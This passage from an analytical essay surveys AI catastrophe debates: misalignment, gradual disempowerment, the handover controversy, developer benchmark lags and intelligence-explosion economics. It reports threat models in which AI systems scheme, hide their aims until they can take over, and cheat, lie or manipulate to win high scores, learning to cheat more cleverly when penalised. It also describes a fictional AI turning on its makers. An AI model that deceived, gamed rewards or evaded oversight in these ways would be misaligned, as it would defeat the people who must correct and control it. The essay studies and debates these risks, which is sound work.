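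Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and sex instead of a wish for as many descendants as possible. For most of history, satisfying these tastes generally helped people leave more descendants. Then people invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which let them satisfy the tastes without that result. A superintelligence would have far more power than humans to satisfy its tastes in ways its makers never intended. It could kill people without hating them, because it wanted the resources they live on.

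The comparison is imperfect because developers can, to some extent, look inside a model and change course when they see a problem, and natural selection could do neither. But training still produces models that differ from what developers want. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that present methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A machine that pursues high scores is less alien than the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but its developers did not choose its goal either.

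### Learning from smaller failures

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. Developers have to align the AI in the first period, and the alignment has to hold in the second, when they can no longer learn from a mistake. The book's online supplement compares this with testing whether a colleague, Bob, would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so the test is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

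The main reply is that nobody will jump from the town to the army. In the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, a participant who works on alignment expects many generations of Bobs, each with slightly more ability and responsibility than the last. One does an intern's work, a later one manages a team, and a still later one might be the real mayor of a town. If training were producing AIs that secretly pursued their own goals, some of them would make mistakes, and people would see increasingly large failures long before any AI could take over the world. Developers could then learn which alignment methods keep working as models improve.

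This participant also objects to treating a takeover as one event, because it would require several abilities, such as hacking and weapons development, that would probably arrive at different times. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete roughly quadruples each year, there should be noticeable gaps between an AI that matches a top hacker, one that matches a top team and one that matches the best intelligence agency. In the book's fictional story, a system called Sable turns against its makers during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. The participant does not believe that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after such a run.

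Others in the discussion answered that even with gradual progress, developers must at some point go from AIs that can't take over to one that can. An AI has a reason to behave while it can't win, and it loses that reason once it can. Developers may catch and correct a hundred schemers, but the only way to test their improved monitoring on an AI that really could take over is to give one the chance. The early models don't need a plan, because a later model could form one when the opportunity arose. The participant who expected gradual warning had thought that an early schemer would have to hide its aims perfectly while failing at other tasks, and wait for a later model to act on them.

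One critic said that before developers build stronger systems, they should show they can solve the easier problem of making their current ones almost never lie in their written reasoning, delete a user's code or worsen a user's psychosis. Another warned that a falling failure rate can look like progress even when the cause of the failures remains. These are good objections to how developers work now, but they don't show that gradual learning is impossible. The participant who defended gradual learning conceded that people might see many failures and explain them all away.

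The dispute therefore depends partly on whether developers would stop when they saw a warning, since a company may be too far into a race to do so. Christiano has long argued for a slow takeoff, which ought to leave time to learn, but he still thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

### What a misaligned machine would mean for a race

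*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes the companies' dilemma as a choice between slowing down and falling behind, or pressing ahead and risking a loss of control. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a company gains nothing by winning the race to superintelligence, because the winner's machine kills the winner and its competitors.

Most people are less certain than the book, so it helps to put numbers on the choice. Suppose two rival governments each value winning at 100, losing to the other at 20, the present situation at 50 and an AI takeover at 0. If both race, each has a 50% chance of winning. Let *m* be the chance that the first superintelligence is misaligned, whoever builds it.

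| | The rival races | The rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| The government races | 60(1 − *m*) | 100(1 − *m*) |
| The government stops | 20(1 − *m*) | 50 |

If *m* is below about 17 per cent, both governments do better in a race than under a joint halt. Between 17 and 50 per cent, both would do better by stopping together, but each gains by racing whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Basu describes. Above 50 per cent, a government that trusts its rival to stop now prefers to stop too, but one that expects its rival to continue still does better by racing, unless misalignment is certain.

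The argument is therefore a stronger case for a verified agreement than for stopping alone. Such an agreement also requires both governments to believe the risk is high. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and Tegmark's earlier judgement that "an AGI race is a suicide race". A government that accepts Trump's premise will see little reason to negotiate the halt that Tegmark's judgement implies.

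### Losing control without a takeover

Even perfect alignment might not leave people in charge. In *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, an exchange about the book, the philosopher William MacAskill says he expects humans to spoil the future even if alignment goes well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over economies, cultures and states without a sudden jump in AI abilities or an AI that seeks power.

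People influence these systems through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting, but also because the systems can't run without them. Kulveit and his co-authors think this dependence matters more than the deliberate acts, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Even terrible governments and ideologies have needed living people to serve them, which limited the harm they could do and still survive.

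The economy depends on people as workers and consumers. People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and can pay for it because they do useful work themselves. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and wages have made up about 60 per cent of its income for over a century. If AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

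Competition would push companies in this direction. A company that insists on human approval for its decisions will be slower than one that doesn't. Copying an AI system takes only computing power, whereas training a human expert takes years, and employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff. Workers and employers may stop developing skills they expect machines to have soon, which would make those machines more necessary when they arrive. Workers might not be able to tell from their pay that they are being replaced. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before machines can do everything.

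Kulveit and his co-authors treat culture as a collection of ideas, customs and stories that compete to spread. Many spread by exploiting human weaknesses, but an ideology that ruined its followers usually disappeared with them, because it depended on people to spread it. If AI systems create, choose and pass on much of a culture, an ideology could keep spreading after it had harmed the people who held it. The researchers see an early, mostly harmless example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

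Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Hadshar fears that a state funded by AI companies could neglect its people. Countries that live on oil revenue, and so need less from their citizens, are a partial precedent. Davidson and colleagues fear that automated armies could be used in a coup, but such armies would reduce a government's need for its citizens even if nobody attempted one. Courts might also become harder to use. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, citizens might need an AI to tell them their rights.

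Kulveit and his co-authors argue that using one of these systems to repair another may not work. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, the burden would shift to the state just as the state came to need its citizens less. People whose taxes once funded the government would now depend on it for their income. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, and the resulting laws could make them richer still.

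The process might stop at what the researchers call relative disempowerment, in which people are wealthy and comfortable but decide very little. They compare it with the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art than ever and reach more people, yet have little influence over the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, and suppliers of food or medicine might find more profitable customers, though entertainment could still be very cheap.

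*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and attributes it to many agents rather than one. That makes it hard to regulate, because each company's model could pass a safety test and do its job properly while the economy as a whole stopped serving people.

### Whether ownership and votes would be enough

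The obvious reply is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. When a machine takes a worker's job, the wage goes to whoever owns the machine, and if the owners are human, people still decide how the money is spent. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. If AI then raises income to 1,000 and eliminates all jobs, the owners receive all of it, and voters can tax them to support everyone else. The loss of wages changes which people are rich, but it does not by itself transfer anything to machines.

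This reply is strong against the simplest version of the economic argument. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might go on benefiting through shares, redistribution or a universal income, but they worry that people could own something without directing it. AI systems might make too many decisions, too quickly, for owners to follow. An owner who checked every decision would earn less than one who didn't, so most would stop checking. Voters could face a similar problem if politicians relied on AI for advice, as the council does in the Apex story.

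Still, owners often leave decisions to managers they don't fully understand, and they can dismiss them when results are bad. An AI that really served its owner could also warn of a general drift away from human interests and help people organise against it. Kulveit and his co-authors need to show that people could not act together even after such warnings. Their best evidence is that competition punishes whoever holds back first, as it does in overfishing and arms races. Governments have sometimes solved such problems, though usually while they still depended on their citizens.

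*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises another assumption in the account, that technological progress continues without interruption. Building data centres and chip factories requires investors, stable supply chains and public consent. If mass unemployment brought down governments or markets, AI development might stall before machines could replace people everywhere.

The first country or company to automate would grow rich and powerful for a time, but winning the race would not protect it from gradual disempowerment if it had close rivals. Competition pushes everyone to remove people from decisions, and the winner could not put them back without falling behind. A single ruler with no rivals could keep people involved without that risk, though it might not want to. The safest position against gradual disempowerment might therefore be the unipolar one that Naam and the writers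 on coups most fear.

### The dispute over a planned handover

People might also give up control on purpose. On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that people at Anthropic commonly think humans should let a superintelligence make some decisions for them. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios attributed the view to some employees associated with Amodei, who think humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it.

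Axios supported its account of Amodei's outlook with some of his own words. Head Topics' *Anthropic創設者がAI統治に関するAxios報道を反論*, a summary in Japanese, mentions a February 2026 New York Times interview in which he spoke favourably about leaving some important decisions on life and safety to AI. It also mentions his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which raises the possibility that AI will one day distribute economic resources. Obsolete quotes another item from the Axios report, an old product slide disclosed in a lawsuit, which described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

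Amodei called the accusation absurd. In a post on X quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared government by AI with autocracy. He wrote that people have claimed since ancient times that autocrats decide faster and better than democracies, and that even if this were true, it would not justify giving up self-determination. He applied the same argument "word for word" to AI. An Anthropic spokesperson added that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

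He also accused Axios of confusing an AI that does a task, such as designing a drug or writing a whole program, with an AI that rules. He wants limits on some tasks too, and repeated Anthropic's statement from early November that it does not expect Claude to be able to build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he dismissed some rivals' talk of human agency as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since they sell much the same automation.

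The denial and the report could both be accurate, because Amodei described his own position and Axios's sources described opinions among the staff. Zvi Mowshowitz found that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements, and that the closest thing to contrary evidence was a slide in a 2023 company presentation. He also suspected that the "top AI executives" in the article were mostly people at OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic. If so, their anonymous claims are weak evidence of Anthropic's plans.

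Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, also rejects a handover. By Mowshowitz's account, he denied that a handover was the "silent consensus" the policy writer Dean Ball had described. Common Dreams quotes an earlier public statement by Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Wang wrote that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to change course. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, replied that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it slow down.

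Barak offers the most specific alternative, as Mowshowitz summarises it. He wants people to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, so that the aligned ones stay ahead and the misaligned ones never become strong enough to endanger the world. He expects people to lose control quickly if they stay on the present path. His plan needs a limit on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz complains that Barak has no good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to a handover, except not building superintelligence, is unstable or worse.

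The people named in the dispute all reject a handover and disagree mainly about how to avoid one. Their stated intentions are less reassuring if the pressures that Kulveit and his co-authors describe are real. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon observed that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to the technology because those that did so have benefited. One such step would be to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in an interview carried by Magzter's *Ultimate Risk AI Pioneer Warns of Danger of Humans Losing Control* that humanity must decide by 2030 whether to allow this. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, wants companies to report to the government how much of this work they have already automated.

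If a handover did happen, it would matter who finished first, because the winner could choose which AI received control and on what terms. But the winner would then give up the control it had raced to obtain. Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian version of a New York Times column, asks Americans to imagine a red button that would make them richer than ever but leave China permanently supreme. He argues that developers' hopes for AI amount to a more extreme version of that bargain, with AI in China's place. A government that raced to superintelligence because it would refuse such a bargain with China could still end up accepting it with its own AI.

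## How far ahead the leading developer is

The usual account assumes that one project builds superintelligence first, with a lead large enough to matter. No superintelligence exists yet, so the closest evidence is the gap between today's developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are usually weeks or a few months apart and have taken turns in the lead. The best Chinese models trail theirs by roughly half a year.

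### How to measure a lag

Developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A benchmark can no longer rank the best models once they get nearly everything right, so no single benchmark can show who was ahead over several years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore combines more than 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

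The method, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. It treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half marks. If D is 150 and a is 0.2, a model at 140 should score about 12 per cent and a model at 160 about 88 per cent. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the available results, so it can compare two models that never took the same test. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, the calculation uses no information about dates or computing power. Any trend over time therefore comes from the scores.

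The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. When the index began, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

To turn scores into a lag, one finds the first model that scored as high as the follower and counts the time between the two releases. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, for example, came out in May 2026 with a score of 153.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score six months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had by then reached 161.3, so Alibaba was also eight points behind. The same calculation for the best model of each of six developers, using Epoch AI's scores up to June 2026, gives these lags:

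| Developer | Best model and release date | ECI | First to score as high | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | 7 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 4 months |
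| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 151.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May 2026 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 7 months |

Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are Chinese companies. Measuring a lag on release day makes the follower look closer than it usually is, because the lag grows until its next release. Google was two weeks behind in February, but in mid-June its best model on the index was still Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was six points below the top score.

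The result also depends on the choice of index. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies much the same rule to a different index and finds GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, only 3.4 months behind. Claude Fable 5 was already nine points higher on that index. All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Nobody can know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level until it does.

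### Seven weeks at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Counting Claude 3 Opus, 17 models took the lead between then and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

Companies hold the lead for longer than individual models do, because a company's leading model is often overtaken by another of its own. OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini in the lead, so the company stayed ahead for 194 days before Google passed it in March 2025. OpenAI regained the lead that April with o3 and kept it through three more models until Gemini 3 Pro arrived seven months later. The 194-day lead began with the first reasoning models, so a new method kept OpenAI ahead for about half a year. A bigger discovery might give its owner a longer lead, as Yudkowsky expects of the breakthrough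 he describes.

Many models take first place by a very small margin. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place by 161 points to 160. Another Epoch AI table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, with a plausible range of about 158 to 170 for each model. Epoch AI says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

The lead has continued to shift since June. In mid-September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, although Fable was ahead on software engineering. By 17 November their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top two places, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4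 Carbon 60 on a separate index from the company Artificial Analysis. The order also depends on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9 per cent to 51.4 on a test of business workflows, but Fable won by 69.9 to 61.2 on a programming test.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Most leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far these models trailed the world's best on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they found the most recent date on which no model had been clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. They recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it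 scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

Open-weight models lagged by four months on average, or six if catching up requires an outright higher score. Epoch AI estimates that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the average gap of eight points represents about seven months of progress. The four-month figure is therefore a low estimate of the lag. An earlier Epoch AI calculation gave a lag of three months and a gap of about seven points.

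The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability separately. Its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step simulated break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

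AISI says these results don't support conclusions about other abilities. They also don't show whether open-weight models will soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". In October, Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on hacking, so the gap may have stopped narrowing.

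Some Chinese models are not open-weight. Alibaba, for example, keeps the weights of Qwen3.7-Max private. Some American developers are also not close to the front. In April 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta still scored below GPT-5, which was then eight months old. A race between the United States and China would involve several developers on each side, with some American developers behind some Chinese ones.

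### What public scores leave out

Outsiders can score only the models they can use, and developers have better ones. Before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, its engineers used them on software migrations that *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) calls "otherwise-infeasible". No public index included the models at the time.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but when a user makes a high-risk request about hacking or biology, an older Opus model answers instead. Only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos, which has no such restriction. A public test of Fable's hacking ability may therefore partly measure the older model, though it is less clear how much ability this conceals. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models*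 (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 10.2 per cent more software vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 5.5 on one of Anthropic's internal tests, but the two were roughly level on the others.

Some models never reach customers. Anthropic had a research version of Claude that took 11 days to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check step by step. A team of 1,000 agents running Fable 5.2, a public model, later did the same job in 30 hours, but customers could not have used the research version to judge how far Anthropic had got.

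Unreleased models make the leader's true advantage larger than public scores suggest only if the leader holds its work back for longer than its rivals do. If it holds its best model back for six months and a rival does so for one, it is five months further ahead than it appears. A developer that publishes its best weights as soon as they are ready has nothing in reserve, so public scores probably understate the gap between the leading closed models and open-weight ones. Epoch AI gives another reason, which is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. AISI's estimate may slightly overstate the gap, because its testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models.

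### How followers catch up

A follower can start from published research, and some of what looks like copying may come from its own experience. Z.ai grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University that released its first GLM model in 2021. Later GLM models have come with technical reports and often with weights that others could study. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation for how a model as small as GLM-5.3 could match leading American ones is that Z.ai is very good at its work and has kept at it for longer than almost anyone.

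Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on the transformer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in 2026, according to Corsummit (2026), a minor website. If that account is right, the $2.7 billion Google paid to recruit him kept him away from rivals for only 22 months.

Training a model on the answers of a rival's model, known as distillation, is quicker than rediscovering the rival's methods. In April, a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* discussed whether Chinese and open-model companies could use distillation to compete with the leaders. Distillation needs access to the stronger model, so a company that limits its best system to vetted customers also makes it harder to copy. That limit would not stop a spy from stealing the leader's weights, which would close the gap at once for anyone with enough computers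 to run them.

Catching up can also take much less computing power than going first. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7 on the ECI in April 2026, almost the same as GPT-5 eight months earlier. By Epoch AI's estimates, training it took about a seventh of the computing power used for GPT-5 (9.7 × 10²⁴ operations against 6.6 × 10²⁵), although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. The leader can use better methods too, so more efficient training does not by itself put a follower ahead.

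### Chips and computing power

A developer with more computing power could stay ahead even if everyone knew the same methods. Developers rent much of their computing power from other companies, so each one's share is hard to measure, and spending is the best recent guide. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If both rates continued, Anthropic could close a twofold spending gap in under two and a half years. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how much computing power goes into research.

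More computing power doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 and scored three points lower.

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the hardware gap is large. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The AI computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If that rate held, about half of all the AI computing power ever sold would be less than nine months old, so a country that lost access to new chips would fall behind quickly even if it had a large stock of older ones.

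Some chips still reach China despite the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The best Chinese models have stayed within about half a year of the leading models on public tests, which suggests that a shortage of chips has so far delayed Chinese developers by months rather than years.

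### Present gaps and faster progress

At least three companies can now build models of about the same ability, which is evidence against one developer getting as far ahead of its rivals as Tegmark's Omega Team. Any of these companies might be in the lead when a takeoff begins, so anyone forecasting the winner has to predict when that will happen as well as how good each company's research will be.

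All the lags come from a period when the ECI's top score rose in a nearly straight line and models were still some way from replacing the people who make them. When Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. So today's lags can't show how long followers would take to catch up if AI were doing most of the research. Followers now catch up by waiting for a rival's release, hiring its staff, training a model and buying chips. If the leader's research sped up and these steps did not, a gap of a few months could contain far more progress than it does now.

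*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using the method behind the ECI to detect such an acceleration. But the method needs benchmark results, and a company that didn't release its newest models could be well into a takeoff before outsiders were able to test them.

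## Whether a head start would grow

The leading developers are only weeks or months apart, but in the usual story even a short lead is enough, because it grows. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Dario Amodei's argument that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". For that to happen, the leader's research has to keep speeding up, so that a lead of a few months amounts to more and more progress.

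The mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research add to a developer's research staff, and the larger staff builds better systems. These are either cleverer researchers or ones that need less computing power, so the same computers can run more of them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how large such a staff could be in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write). On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands of human ones. The estimate allows for a tenfold error either way and assumes that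 an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. The returns to research effort, r, measure the net effect as the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*). For example, r is 1 if doubling the effort makes software twice as efficient, and 2 if it makes software four times as efficient.

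Chan and colleagues write the loop as an equation. Let A be the quality of a project's software and E the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour speeds up the work. Once AI does all the research, twice the software quality means twice the effective staff, so E is proportional to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and r is λ/β. This is why progress accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when it is below. No acceleration can last forever, because computers have physical limits. This does the same work as Bostrom's equation, but economists can try to measure its terms.

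### A three-month lead under three values of r

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Two projects follow the same path, three months apart. Each project's software level, S, starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year, and doubling the labour doubles the work done (λ = 1). With t in years, the equation gives S = 1 + t if r is 0.5, S = e^t if r is 1, and S = (1 − t/2)^(−2) if r is 2. The table shows the leader's level, with its ratio to the follower's level in brackets.

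| Time since the leader started | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0 (1.14) | 2.7 (1.28) | 4 (1.6) |
| 1.75 years | 2.8 (1.10) | 5.8 (1.28) | 64 (4) |
| 1.9 years | 2.9 (1.09) | 6.7 (1.28) | 400 (12) |

When r is 1, the leader stays about 1.28 times ahead for good. When r is 0.5, that ratio shrinks towards 1. When r is 2, the leader is only 1.6 times ahead after a year, but 12 times ahead eleven months later. This last curve goes to infinity at two years, which no real project could do, so only the part before that is meaningful.

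Most comparisons of today's models track only the lag, which would stay at three months while the leader's advantage in capability grew.

Copying would shorten the lag, and it would help most when progress is steep. If r is 2 and the follower has cut its lag to one month by the time the leader is 1.75 years in, the leader is 1.8 times ahead instead of four times. A head start grows only against rivals with similar resources. A follower with twice the leader's computers could run twice as many AI researchers and would move along the same curve at double speed. It would catch up six months after the leader started, for all three values of r, and then pull ahead.

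### Estimates of r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill looked more closely at the data behind such claims. For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, they compared growth in published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with growth in how efficiently software used computing power. Their central estimates of r, as Chan and colleagues report them, lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

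The uncertainty is large. The 90 per cent interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, span the threshold, so they are consistent with either an explosion or a fizzle.

Using the average of the central estimates (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), Chan and his co-authors calculate that after full automation each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. On the same numbers, a leader three months ahead would by then have about 11 times its rival's software quality. A leader six months ahead, roughly the current lead over the best Chinese developers, would have almost 40 times. This is again only arithmetic, and it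 assumes that nothing else slows progress and nobody copies anything.

Ho and Whitfill warn against trusting estimates like these. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas that came from elsewhere, such as residual connections, a way of wiring a network that owes much to work on computer vision. Counting only the staff and computers of AI companies leaves out academic research. To measure output, they had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume steady progress.

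Economists also devised the underlying model for whole economies, in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Here it has to describe a research staff that grows a thousandfold in a few years. It sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough of them it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. It also mostly accounts for the number of researchers, whereas people who worry about an intelligence explosion are thinking of cleverer ones. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would achieve very little. If intelligence matters more than numbers, the true r could be higher than the estimates. It could also be lower, since intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than the efficiency that researchers measure.

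### Whether computing power would hold everyone back

An AI researcher with an idea still has to test it on a computer. If software improves a hundredfold and the number of computers stays the same, most of the additional AI researchers might be waiting to run their experiments. Or they might design smaller and better experiments and need fewer computers per discovery.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power, and an explosion only requires r to be above 1. When σ is below 1, research needs both, and extra labour soon adds nothing. Whitfill and Wu show that in this case an explosion would require software progress to accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they think is implausible.

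The estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing and researchers can replace each other, uses figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. Over that time chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought more computing per employee. The size of that shift gives a σ of 2.58, which would make a software explosion possible.

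A second estimate measured computing power by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. Raw computing had become cheaper, but these experiments had become more expensive because the largest models had grown so fast. On this measure, σ is −0.10. Theory does not allow a negative value, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all. The answer therefore depends on whether discoveries made in small experiments still work in large models, and 27 observations cannot settle that.

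The figures are also rough. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. Both results could be wrong if the true ratio changed over the decade, though an incorrect ratio would not affect them if the true one stayed constant.

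Ho and Whitfill consider a case between the two, in which extra labour always helps but helps less without extra computers. If computing power makes up about two-thirds of research spending, as they guess, all their values of r must be divided by three. The central estimates then fall below 1, so a head start would shrink.

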